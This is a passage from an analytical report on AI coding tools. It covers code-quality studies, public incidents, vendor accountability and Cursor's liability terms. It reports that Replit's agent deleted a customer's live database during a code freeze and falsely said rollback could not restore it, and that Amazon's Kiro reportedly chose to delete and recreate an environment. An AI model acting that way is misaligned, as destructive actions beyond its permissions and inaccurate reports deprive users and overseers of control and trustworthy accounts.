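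Nearly four-fifths of the issues were gone, most of them in under a year. It isn't fair to compare this with the multi-year lifetimes of security flaws in older software, because a free program could have flagged every one of these issues on the day the AI tool wrote it, so nobody had to wait for them to be discovered. Design problems, such as price rules scattered over three files, are closer to true latent defects. Liu and colleagues note that static analysis misses most of these problems, and their study gives no figure for how long they last.

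The study also counted an issue as resolved if a developer deleted or rewrote the whole file, even if nobody had repaired the issue itself. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and judged that about 86% of the warnings were real. Their published accuracy figures imply that 48 of those 99 issues were still in the code, about twice the 22.7% rate in the full dataset. The sample is small and may come from only a few commits, but it is a reason to treat 22.7% as a rough figure that could be too low.

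The study's most serious limit is its lack of a human-written control group. Liu and colleagues left one out on purpose, because many developers use AI without leaving a trace, so a supposedly human sample would contain AI code. That is a sensible reason, but without a control group, their numbers can't show whether people would have left fewer problems behind.

AI commits removed 439,817 code smells and added 432,748, a net reduction of 7,069. The counting rule slightly favours the tools, because it treats any old warning that vanished from the file as a fix but counts a new warning against the tool only if it is on a changed line. The true reduction may be smaller, or there may have been a slight increase. But the commits added about 1.5 security issues for each one they removed.

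The tools add about as many code smells as they remove, but they make security issues more common. Code smells slow down the firm's own programmers, while security issues put other people's data at risk. Market discipline would produce roughly this pattern if it worked only on harm to the buyer. Liu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation: code smells follow repetitive patterns that a model can easily clean up, while security depends on how the whole program behaves. Both explanations could be true.

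### Is AI-written code harder to change than human code?

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) compare AI-written code with human code in *Will It Survive?*. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests (proposed sets of changes that colleagues can review before accepting) in 215 open-source projects. About half came from AI agents and half from people, and every line was tracked for at least five months. Developers did not change the agents' lines sooner than human lines in the same projects. When each pull request counted equally, an agent's line was 17% less likely to be changed at any given moment, but the difference was not statistically significant when each line counted equally.

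Bug fixes also made up similar shares of the later commits that changed agent code (35.6%) and human code (32.5%). But survival is an ambiguous sign of quality, since a line of code may last because it is good or because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

In their later paper, Rahman and colleagues describe two studies by other researchers that reached different answers. In one, human-written lines lasted longer than those of every agent. In the other, AI code lasted about as long as human code but needed 49% more corrective changes. Rahman and colleagues then reanalyzed their own data in 88 ways to see how much the method mattered. For code from Copilot and similar supervised tools, the direction of the result almost never changed. For Devin, it depended on the statistical method. Across projects, developers changed Devin's code sooner in 15 of 22 versions of the analysis,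 but in only 3 once the researchers accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together.

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested maintainability more directly, with an experiment. In the first phase, volunteers added a feature to a small recipe-search program in Java, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second, 75 new participants each received one of those solutions at random and extended it without AI help. Across both phases, 95% of the 151 participants were professional developers.

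The median time for the second change was 136 minutes on AI-assisted code and 173 minutes on unassisted code, but times varied so much between people that the difference could easily be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower on AI-assisted code). Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, and they had 75. That was enough to rule out a very large slowdown but not a moderate one. The program was also small, the tools dated from late 2024, and each newcomer made just one change.

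He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, found clearer signs of trouble in whole projects. They identified 806 open-source repositories (an earlier version of the paper had 807) whose developers had added a settings file for Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They compared these with 1,380 similar repositories that had no such file, before and after the date of adoption. In the first month, the adopting projects added several times as much code as expected. After two months the gain had gone. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both stayed up. (One passage of the paper gives 25% for complexity, but the table of results has 42%.)

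The debt seems too small to explain the loss of the speed gain from Cursor. The study's models do link more complex code to slower work later, but it estimates that complexity would have had to rise about threefold to cancel the gain, and it rose far less. The study suggests that many developers also grew frustrated and stopped using the tool. A settings file can't show whether this happened, because it records only that somebody tried Cursor, not that the team kept using it.

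The fourth study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The study's main estimate is that the use of AI tools caused an increase of about 46%, and that other changes over the same months caused the rest.

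Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, did not increase as a share of all pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they are weak evidence about maintenance, because developers revert changes that visibly break something, usually soon, rather than code that is tedious to work with. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures do not capture defects, incidents or maintainability.

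### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the amount of code. Borg and colleagues gave everyone the same small task, so AI assistance had little chance to make the program longer, though it did in a few cases. One participant added 10,788 lines, when the median among AI users was 123. In the Cursor study, project growth explained most of the extra warnings. After allowing for size and pace of work, He and colleagues found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings but a 9% increase in complexity. A page of AI-written code may therefore be about as easy to change as a page of human code, while the whole project becomes harder to maintain because it contains so much more code.

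The settings differ as well. The typical project in the Cursor study had three contributors and no obligation to review anything. The company had paid reviewers, but as volume grew, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from one fell from 39% to 21%. The company's tools were also up to a year and a half newer, so some of its better result may reflect better models. But its code grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million over the period, and if the Cursor study is right about the effect of code size, that growth will make maintenance harder later.

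It is too early to say how much, because none of the four studies followed AI-written code for even three years, and the core of this firm's code dates from 2012. The evidence so far suggests that AI tools produce a lot more code, and that this code isn't dramatically harder to change line for line.

### What an employer can see

Unlike outside researchers, an employer pays for the subscriptions, holds the usage logs, and can require its staff to label AI-written changes. The company in the 802-developer study did all of this and gave the researchers 28 months of records, but they still could not separate the effects of three successive Claude models on output. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, a month with no new model, they found as large an effect as for the real dates. The logs did not record which model a developer had used, and use of AI was rising everywhere at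 once. Slow maintenance is harder to measure than pull requests, which are easy to count and appear immediately, and an employer would have to trace it to a particular tool years later.

By the end of that study, about 90% of the firm's pull requests carried the AI label. A firm in that position has hardly any new human-written code left for comparison.

Even code correctly labeled as an AI agent's may be partly written by people. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 pull requests that a widely used dataset attributes to AI agents. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, a person had made some of the changes in 22% and all of them in 6%, and the rest were unclear. Humans also make most of the later edits to agent code, so if a file has become hard to work with after two years, the cause may be the agent, the people who patched it, or both.

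In many organisations, some AI use is unlabelled. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of recent pull requests in public projects from AI developers and other organisations that do AI work, and describes this as a minimum. One codebase may also contain the work of several tools. Repositories in Liu and colleagues' dataset used about 1.4 of the five tools studied on average, counting only uses that left a signature.

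Staff turnover also makes maintenance problems harder to trace. Of the 564 developers in the main analysis of the 802-developer study, only 246 were active throughout, though some of the others joined late because the firm was growing. A manager who wants to know why a piece of code looks as it does will often find that the person who asked the tool for it has left, or never read it closely.

Published comparisons are not much help in choosing a better tool. In Liu and colleagues' data, Gemini had the highest share of commits with at least one issue (14.8%) and Copilot the lowest (7.5%), but Claude had the most issues per commit (1.95) and Devin the fewest (0.89). The ranking depends on the measure, and Liu and colleagues warn that the gaps may reflect how people use each tool. Benchmarks that grade maintainability, which a later section covers, may eventually be more useful.

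A firm could run its own trial by giving different tools to different teams and timing later changes, but the trial would have to be large. Borg and colleagues calculated that they needed 128 developers doing the same task to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They had 75, and couldn't distinguish from chance a gap of 37 minutes, about a fifth of the time taken. A bank or a large software company could manage a trial of the size needed, but a firm of six people or most firms with twenty programmers could not.

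### Who inside the firm has a reason to look?

The manager who chooses the tool and the programmers who maintain the code are often different people, and the manager may be judged on this quarter's output. The analysis so far has left this out by treating the firm as a single buyer that bears its own costs.

The 802-developer study shows how a target can hide repair work. The firm counted merged pull requests, including bug fixes, so if an AI tool writes a faulty feature and a developer later repairs it twice, the count goes up by three. He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new AI-written ones. Repairing old faults would be a real benefit, but the firm's target would have rewarded both kinds of fix equally.

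Staff who gained little from the tool can also end up with the extra work. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied open-source projects after the introduction of GitHub Copilot. Less experienced contributors accounted for most of the increase in output. The experienced core developers reviewed 6.5% more code, and their original output fell by 19%. In a company, the same shift would appear in the accounts as senior salaries that the firm was already paying, with no invoice linking it to the coding tool.

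There is reason to expect the market to do better than this. A firm can become dissatisfied with a tool without proving that it caused a problem, and experienced programmers tell each other which tools produce messy code. Coding agents also have to work in the code they wrote earlier. If that code is tangled, the agent will take longer and fail more often, and the customer will notice while still paying for the agent. And if AI makes clean-up cheap enough, old technical debt matters less. The numbers of code smells added and removed are nearly equal, which suggests that some of this is already happening.

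Still, a slower agent does not clearly hurt its vendor. Where customers pay by usage, tangled code makes the agent read and rewrite more, which raises the bill. At the company, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Heavier use of agents probably explains most of that, and the study does not link it to messy code. But a manager could not easily tell from the bill whether heavier use or messy code had raised it.

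The same company switched tools readily. Its developers were using Cursor by February 2025. Claude Code arrived around the middle of that year and quickly became the main tool, and the firm dropped Cursor in February 2026. It had used Cursor for about a year, which was long enough to compare speed, price and convenience, but much too short to learn how hard the code would be to maintain over the decade or more that the firm may keep it.

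## Who pays when the software fails, and does the tool's maker lose customers?

A public failure gives customers a much clearer reason to leave a tool vendor than slow maintenance does, because everyone can see that something broke and reporters ask whose product caused it. If customers punish vendors for bad code at all, we would expect to see it after public failures.

Four incidents have enough of a public record to trace who paid. The sample is skewed because we know only about incidents that somebody noticed. In the first two, an AI agent directly damaged a live system. The other two involve faults in finished software and are more like the booking site.

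| Incident | Fault | Time until somebody noticed | Who bore the loss | Is the AI's role disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Agent deleted a customer's live database | Almost none | The customer, less a refund | No |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Cost-tracking service down for 13 hours | Almost none | Amazon and users of the service | Yes |
| Moltbook, early 2026 | Database open to anyone | Days | Moltbook's users | No, though the evidence is the founder's word |
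| Lovable apps, 2025–26 | Missing or weak access rules in many apps | Unknown for most apps | App owners and their users | The vendor disputes its responsibility |

### Failures that showed at once

Replit sells a service that uses an AI agent to build apps and then hosts them. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was partway through a twelve-day experiment with the service when the agent deleted his live database. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, and told him that the rollback function could not restore the database. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but in his own posts on X, which LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that the rollback had worked after all. In both accounts he got his data back, and his main loss was time.

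Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly called the deletion unacceptable. He said his staff had worked through the weekend on automatically separating test databases from live ones, and were also improving rollback and building a mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making any. NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Nobody disputes the AI's role, because Masad himself said the agent deleted the data.

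All five conditions for market discipline held here. Lemkin noticed the damage, did so in time to act, knew which tool had caused it, bore the loss and could have stopped using the tool. He also had a large audience. Replit responded within days, and its business did not visibly suffer. In September 2025 it announced that it had raised $250 million at a valuation of $3 billion. A year later, when it opened a London office, Replit (2026) cited growing demand from individuals, small businesses and large companies. A press release is weak evidence, and rapid growth can hide the customers who leave. But even if hardly anyone left, market discipline may still have worked, since the fear of losing customers could have prompted the quick repair.

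The Amazon case is harder to interpret. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies and sells a coding agent called Kiro. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* summarises a Financial Times report that AWS engineers let Kiro change a system in mid-December 2025. The agent reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment," which interrupted the system for 13 hours.

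An AWS spokesperson told CRN, in *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, that user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls," caused the outage. In a longer statement, included in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem, and that a second incident reported by the Financial Times had not affected any service that customers use.

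Both accounts could be true. Kiro may have chosen to delete the environment, and the engineers may have given it permissions it should never have had. Amazon was the tool vendor, the developer and the deploying firm, so it bore most of the cost and had the records it needed to find the cause. It said it had since made a second person's review mandatory for access to live systems, as a company should when it pays for its own tool's mistakes.

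But Amazon also wants to sell Kiro to others, which gives it a reason to blame the engineers. An outside customer with the same problem would have to argue about the cause with a vendor that has a strong incentive to say "user error." Other Kiro customers could not take the incident into account until the press reported it about two months later. Any effect on sales is also impossible to see in a business as large as AWS, whose order backlog CRN put at $244 billion.

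### Leaks that nobody noticed at first

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and chat, went viral soon after its launch in late January 2026. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how its researchers found within minutes of looking that anyone could read and change everything in the site's database, including 1.5 million access tokens (which work like passwords for the agents), 35,000 email addresses and private messages. The agents belonged to about 17,000 people.

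CPO Magazine reports that Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz, and that its founder, Matt Schlicht, had said he did not write a single line of the code. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that the site was "completely vibe-coded with zero human touch," and that Wiz had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded apps. This is good evidence that AI wrote the code, although it comes from a founder who was also promoting his site.

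Moltbook's users bore the risk, since they had to treat their tokens and messages as stolen even if no one had copied them. Its owner did well, because Meta bought the company in March 2026. Public criticism was mostly about vibe coding, which dozens of tools support, so no single vendor had much reason to fear losing sales.

Lovable is a better test because its name did become associated with the flaw. Its tool builds web apps from written instructions, mostly for people who can't program. Much of a typical Lovable app runs in the visitor's browser and requests data straight from a database, often hosted by a company called Supabase. The request includes a key that every visitor's browser receives, so having the key doesn't show that someone is allowed to see the data. Protection depends on row-level security, which is a set of database rules for which rows each user may read or change.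 If the rules are missing or too loose, any visitor can read other people's records, as on the walking-holiday firm's booking site.

Matt Palmer reports in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) that he found this problem on 20 March 2025. He and a colleague then scanned 1,645 Lovable apps and found that 170 of them, about one in ten, exposed data. Palmer worked for Replit, a Lovable competitor, but other researchers have since found the same kind of exposure.

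Lovable denies that it is at fault. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the vulnerability as disputed because Lovable says that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their app. This argument has some merit, because only the owner knows which data should be public. A restaurant, for example, wants strangers to read its menu but not its reservations. But according to Lovable's own figures, reported in Stan (2026), *Lovable*, 80% of the people who build with it are non-technical. Few of them could check a row-level security rule or would know that one existed.

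Three security companies have since measured how common such exposures are: Red Access (reported in Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*, 2026), UpGuard (reported in Loupia's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, 2026), and Crissy Field, working with the German newspaper Handelsblatt (reported in Cornelißen's *Lovable-Apps*, 2026).

| Company, 2026 | What it examined | What it found |
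|---|---|---|
| Red Access, May | 380,000 public apps and other assets built with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify | About 5,000 (1.3%) contained sensitive company data |
| UpGuard, September | Databases hosted by Supabase | 16,326 readable without a login, over half of them with personal data |
| Crissy Field, November | 34,545 Lovable projects that use Supabase | 24,664 (71%) sent database records without a login, 7,403 (21%) with email addresses |

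The 71% figure overstates the harm, because many of those records must be menus, price lists and similar data that the owners meant to publish. Some of the email addresses will be ordinary contact details. But the Crissy Field analysis also found more than 80,000 profiles from one forum and over 200,000 chat messages, which are much less likely to have been made public on purpose. UpGuard blames apps built by AI coding agents for the open databases it found, though programmers who write their own code also use Supabase. The link to AI is firmer in the Crissy Field data because every project came from Lovable.

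The Crissy Field projects first appeared in a web archive between December 2025 and September 2026, at least six months after Palmer published the flaw in May 2025. Some of the projects may be older than their first appearance in the archive, and nobody knows how long each one had been open. Still, an owner whose app leaked in September 2026 was exposed to a type of fault that Lovable had known about for more than a year.

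By Lovable's own figures, its sales grew quickly over the same period. The company announced $100 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) in July 2025, and Stan reports that it claimed $500 million by June 2026. Lovable might have grown faster without the flaw, but a fivefold rise in revenue in the year after the flaw was widely reported suggests that customers put little pressure on the company over it.

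### CrowdStrike: when everybody knows who did it

In the Lovable case, late discovery and misplaced cost occur together, so it is hard to tell which protected the vendor. A failure in ordinary software, CrowdStrike's Falcon, helps to separate them. Falcon is a security program that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million computers. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and the crashes disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals for days.

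The programming mistake behind the crash had been in Falcon since February, but CrowdStrike's tests missed it, and it did no harm until the July update triggered it. Within hours it was widely known that CrowdStrike was responsible, and the company admitted it. If slow discovery and doubt about who was responsible were the only obstacles to market discipline, CrowdStrike should have lost a lot of business.

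CrowdStrike's customers bore most of the losses from the outage. Parametrix, which models and insures technology failures, estimated that it cost the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. Claims Journal's *Fortune 500’s Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) gives an average loss of $44 million per company, which implies that about 120 of the 500 were affected. The average ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Health care lost the most in total, at $1.94 billion, followed by finance at $1.15 billion and air travel at $0.86 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

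Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of this, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. Large companies usually agree to bear the first part of any loss themselves, and many had policies with low limits. That left them with between $4.3 billion and $4.9 billion. CyberCube, another modelling company, put insured losses across the whole cyber insurance market at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Cybersecurity Dive notes that this could be the worst single loss that cyber insurers had suffered in 20 years. All these numbers are estimates from models, published within about two weeks of the outage, and the $5.4 billion leaves out every smaller company. (Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over its losses, in a case that a later section covers.)

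Few customers left CrowdStrike after the outage. For the quarter ending in October 2024, the company reported that it had kept about 97% of its existing subscription revenue, down less than half a percentage point from the quarter before. Investors had expected customers to leave. The company's shares fell 11% on the day of the outage and were down by more than a third two weeks later, losing about $30 billion in market value, though technology shares in general were also falling by then. CrowdStrike's shares had regained their old price by early 2025.

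CrowdStrike also suffered losses, but they were small compared with its customers' losses. It added $153 million in new annual recurring revenue in that quarter, down from $223 million a year earlier. It spent tens of millions of dollars on the aftermath and gave customers extra products and more flexible terms to persuade them to stay. Customers put some pressure on the company, and it began to release this kind of update in stages and gave them more control over the timing.

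One likely reason is that security software is slow to replace, since a company may have it on tens of thousands of computers under a contract that lasts several years. Coding tools are much easier to switch, so a tool vendor that caused a failure this obvious might lose more customers than CrowdStrike did. A hospital that couldn't open its records on 19 July knew which company to complain to, but the forum members whose profiles Crissy Field found have probably never heard of Lovable.

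### What investors think a flaw costs

CrowdStrike is only one company, and its share price moved for many reasons. Economists use event studies to look for an average effect across many cases. They first estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then subtract the expected return from the actual return around the day of the news. The difference is called the abnormal return:

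abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rₘ)

Here R is the return on the company's shares, Rₘ is the return on the market, and α and β come from an earlier period without the news. If a company has α = 0 and β = 1.2, we would expect its shares to rise by 1.2% when the market rises by 1%. If they rise by only 0.6%, the abnormal return is −0.6%.

The best-known study of this kind on software vendors, Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal's *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (2007), covered 147 announcements of security flaws between 1999 and 2004. Vendors lost an average of about 0.6% of their market value per announcement, or roughly $860 million, though very large vendors such as Microsoft raise the dollar average. The percentage loss was larger when the flaw was severe and when the vendor had no patch ready. It was also larger for smaller vendors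 and those with more competition.

This is evidence for market discipline. The defects were latent, and investors expected them to cost the vendor money once they came to light. Having a patch ready reduced the loss, so vendors also had a reason to work on repairs before disclosure.

The 0.6% probably does not apply to ordinary flaws today. The study drew on announcements in newspapers and from security organisations, so it covers flaws that somebody considered newsworthy. If every flaw reduced a vendor's value by 0.6%, 100 flaws in a year would reduce it by about 45% (1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45). Large vendors had hundreds of entries in the public catalogue in 2026 and did not collapse. Investors presumably expect a steady supply of flaws and react only to the ones that surprise them.

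A bigger problem with applying the result to coding tools is that Telang and Wattal studied flaws in products that carried the vendor's own name. When a coding assistant leaves out an access check, the flaw appears in a product that carries the customer's name. The Lovable entry is unusual because the catalogue lists it against the tool. In most cases, the bad news will be about the firm that deployed the software.

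Deploying firms do suffer when they lose people's data. Shinichi Kamiya, Jun-Koo Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms*, examined attacks on listed American companies between 2005 and 2017. Where attackers took personal financial information, such as card numbers, the company's shares fell by around 1% in the three days around the news. The loss in market value was much larger than the direct costs of the attack, which suggests that investors expected lasting damage to reputation. Sales growth also slowed afterwards at large companies and retailers. Share prices did not fall significantly when attackers took no such information.

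So a listed retailer has some reason to care about the security of the code it runs, and it could pass that pressure on by choosing its tools carefully. A firm of six people has no share price, so it lacks this incentive. Even for a listed company, a 1% fall is modest, and it depends on what the thief took. The names, home addresses and holiday dates that the booking site leaked would probably not have counted as financial information, even though they could lead to a burglary.

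The MOVEit attacks of 2023 show that a breach can affect the supplier of faulty code very differently from the firms that run it. MOVEit is a file-transfer program made by Progress Software. A criminal group found a flaw in it before Progress did, and used it to steal data from more than 2,700 organisations, which held records on over 90 million people. Those organisations had to investigate, notify the people affected and answer lawsuits. Progress also faced lawsuits and investigations, but its revenue rose that year and the next. Acquisitions explain much of the growth, and MOVEit was a small part of its business, so the growth isn't evidence that MOVEit's customers forgave the company. Still, the case shows that a supplier can survive comfortably after a latent flaw in its product has harmed tens of millions of people, even when its customers know which program was at fault.

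### Do vendors respond to harm or to embarrassment?

Critics of the vendors can overstate what these sales figures show. Replit, Amazon and CrowdStrike all changed their products or procedures after a failure, and customers who stayed may have chosen sensibly. Customers can put pressure on a vendor without leaving, as long as the vendor believes they might leave.

Vendors responded fastest where the failure was easiest to see. Within days, Replit publicly apologized to one customer with a large following, gave him a refund and added new safeguards. He also got his data back. Lovable received a private warning in March 2025 and introduced a security scan for its customers' apps in April. Palmer objected that the scan checked only whether access rules existed, not whether they worked. If Crissy Field's figures are even roughly right, thousands of Lovable apps were still exposed in 2026.

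A more charitable explanation is that Lovable's problem is technically harder. Replit could solve its problem by changing its own hosting service, but Lovable has to guess which data each customer wants to keep private, and even a vendor that cared a great deal might get that wrong.

A vendor can choose which settings apply when its customer doesn't choose any. It could make every database table private by default and have the owner open the ones the public should see. More apps would then appear broken at first, with pages missing their content, and a beginner briefly comparing two tools would probably prefer the one whose app worked straight away. The safer default would cost the vendor sales now, and its benefit would appear months later, if the owner ever noticed it.

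The Red Access findings involve a similar choice. Axios reports that some of the tools made new apps public unless the user changed a setting, and that search engines had indexed many of them. Employees had built these apps, often without their company's knowledge, and some contained company data that was meant to stay internal. Making apps private by default is easy and doesn't require the vendor to assess their code, so technical difficulty is an unlikely reason that some vendors had not done it by May 2026. But a public app is easier to share, and each shared app advertises the tool that made it.

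Vendors do not always ignore latent harm. Lovable released its scan a month before Palmer published the flaw, probably in response to his warning, and it knew that he was likely to publish. In all of the leaks described here, pressure on the vendor began when outside researchers looked for exposed data and told the press. Their work reveals a latent defect before an attacker does, and it tells buyers which vendor was involved. Market discipline on hidden flaws may therefore depend heavily on how many such researchers there are and which products they examine. They tend to choose well-known tools whose apps are easy to find. All of Lovable's apps share a recognisable structure, so a researcher can scan thousands of them at once. Outside researchers cannot do the same for code that a general coding assistant writes into a company's private systems.

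Refunds do little to change this. Replit's refund returned what Lemkin had paid for the tool, and his losses were modest. The walking-holiday firm would get back about $600 if its vendor refunded every month of its subscription, and its customers would get nothing. (The vendors' terms, which the next section covers, often promise less than that.)

### Tools that sign their work look worse

A count of the flaws traced to each tool, such as Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar, would mislead a buyer trying to choose a tool by its security record rather than its publicity. The Radar was built for such comparisons. Its founder, Hanqing Zhao, says in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* that "we need a feedback loop" to identify the riskiest tools.

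The Radar can trace a flaw to a tool only if the commit credits the tool, and tools differ widely in how often that happens. Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, analysed 14,300 commits from 7,393 established open-source projects. Among commits linked to Claude, 80.5% explicitly credited the AI, compared with 9.0% for Copilot. This is partly because Claude Code adds a credit line by default. Kraishan found the commits by searching their messages for the names of AI tools, so the sample omits work that mentions no tool, and the true shares must be lower.

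Suppose two tools have each caused 100 published flaws, and the first signs 80% of its work while the second signs 9%. A tracker will record 80 flaws for the first and 9 for the second. If the first vendor halves its flaws to 50, the tracker will still record 40, more than four times its rival's count. To match the rival's record, the first vendor would have to eliminate nearly nine-tenths of its flaws, though it could also lower its count by no longer signing its work.

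Some tools leave few or no signatures on commits. The census *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* searched for settings files as well as signatures. In data up to December 2024, it found Cursor's settings file in 28,909 projects but no commits with Cursor's signature. The count also depends on the search method. In data up to October 2025, a search for Anthropic's bot account alone found 28,154 Claude Code commits. Adding a search for credit lines in commit messages raised the total to 850,157, so the first search alone missed 97% of them. OpenAI's Codex, the largest agent by pull requests, had left its signature on only 843 commits.

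Zhao says that signatures help explain why Claude Code leads the count. But a headline such as "Claude Code tops the list of AI-caused flaws" would be accurate, and few readers would ask about signatures.

A fairer measure would divide each tool's recorded flaws by its signed commits. If a tool signs 9% of its sound code and 9% of its faulty code, the missing signatures cancel out, and the rate is right even though both counts are far too low. This works only if developers remove signatures from good and bad code equally often, and OpenClaw's developers removed most of theirs from a project with hundreds of security advisories. The tools also do different jobs. The census found that agents working through pull requests mostly appear to build new features, while those visible in commits mostly appear to do maintenance. A new login page has more opportunities for a security flaw than a corrected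 spelling mistake, so the maintenance agents would look safer even if both kinds were equally reliable.

So far, the penalty for crediting AI seems mild. Kraishan found that commits with an explicit AI credit received 23% more questions and 21% more comments, with no increase in hostility. The share of commits with such a credit rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to 40% in late 2025, so developers evidently don't mind admitting that they used AI. The greater danger is that buyers, insurers or courts will start to rely on the counts, and vendors will then find it cheaper to remove the credit than to fix the code.

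People can also blame the wrong party when nobody consults a tracker. In November 2026, after a series of outages at banks and elsewhere, Forlini (2026) reported in *A failure of implementation* that AI had played an indirect part in some of them. IT staff were hurrying to install patches for flaws that AI had found, and some of the patches caused systems to fail. In such cases, the AI model had correctly identified a flaw that had probably been in the software for years. But a customer who hears only that "AI caused the outage" may blame the company that found the flaw, when the fault lies with whoever wrote the original code, wrote the patch or skipped the testing.

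Surveys have a related weakness. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. Even if that is true, it is little evidence about whether AI code is worse than human code. At a firm where 90% of changes are labelled as AI code, we would expect about 90% of the outages that come from code changes to involve AI code, even if the tools made mistakes at the same rate as people. And a manager who learns that AI code caused an outage still doesn't know whether a different vendor's tool would have avoided it.

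Zhao's team is building models that recognise AI-written code from its style, such as how it names variables and handles errors. If they succeed, a vendor will gain much less by leaving its code unmarked. But to help a buyer choose between vendors, these detectors would have to tell one company's code from another's, which is harder than telling AI code from human code. They would also have to keep doing so each time a vendor releases a new model.

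## What do the makers of coding tools promise about the code?

Suppose the walking-holiday firm could prove that its coding assistant left out the access check. To recover money from the vendor it would still need a legal claim, and that depends first on the terms the office manager accepted when she signed up. Vendors promise almost nothing about the code in these terms. (Some laws override them, as a later section explains.)

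### Cursor's terms, clause by clause

In September 2026, Anysphere's *Terms of Service* applied to anyone who used Cursor without a separate business contract. Anysphere supplies the tool and its output, including code, "as is", so the user accepts any faults. It also excludes implied warranties, which are promises that the law adds to a sale even if nobody states them. One is that a product is fit for its ordinary use. Another is that it is fit for the buyer's particular purpose, if the seller knows that purpose and the buyer relies on the seller's judgement. That second promise could be a problem for the maker of a coding tool, because the office manager told the assistant what she wanted the site to do. Anysphere also declines to promise that the code is secure or that anyone will correct its errors.

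Under Cursor's terms, users accept responsibility for evaluating its suggestions and for "bearing all risks" of using them. Cursor added this warning on 19 June 2025, according to *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025), a note for a project that tracks changes to such terms. Under another clause, users who switch on a feature that runs suggested code without anyone approving it first accept the risk of outages, software defects, data loss and security vulnerabilities, and are responsible for any testing and monitoring.

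Anysphere also limits what it would owe if a claim succeeded anyway. It excludes indirect loss, including lost profits and goodwill. Lawyers argue about where direct loss ends, but it is roughly the shortfall in what the buyer paid for, and indirect loss is the harm that follows from it. The booking site's subscription fees might count as direct loss, but cancelled holidays and a damaged reputation almost certainly would not. Anysphere caps its liability for any remaining loss at the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the six months before "the event or circumstance giving rise to the claim."

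The user also owes Anysphere an indemnity, a promise to cover its losses from claims that arise from misuse of the tool, from a breach of the terms or of any law, or from rights in the material that the user typed in. If the leak put the firm in breach of a privacy law, and one of the firm's customers sued Anysphere, Anysphere could plausibly bill the firm for its defence.

Finally, the terms give a user one year to start a claim under US federal law and two years under state law. The two-year limit matters more because claims for breach of contract or negligence usually arise under state law. Each user must sue alone, in one of two Texas counties. People with small claims usually sue as a group, because a single claim for $120 is not worth a lawyer's time.

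Companies that sign Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* get somewhat better terms. In the October 2026 version, Anysphere warrants that the tool will work substantially as its documentation describes, but it still provides the suggestions "as is". Liability is capped at 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The same one-year and two-year deadlines apply, and they bind only the customer.

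A cap of one year's fees can be high for a large customer. The software firm with 802 developers was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code by April 2026. A company with 500 developers that spent as much per developer on Cursor would have a cap of about $5.1 million. But the business agreement also excludes lost data, revenue and profits, whether the loss is direct or indirect, and these losses make up much of what a breach or an outage costs.

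### Did the terms change when Cursor became Grok Build?

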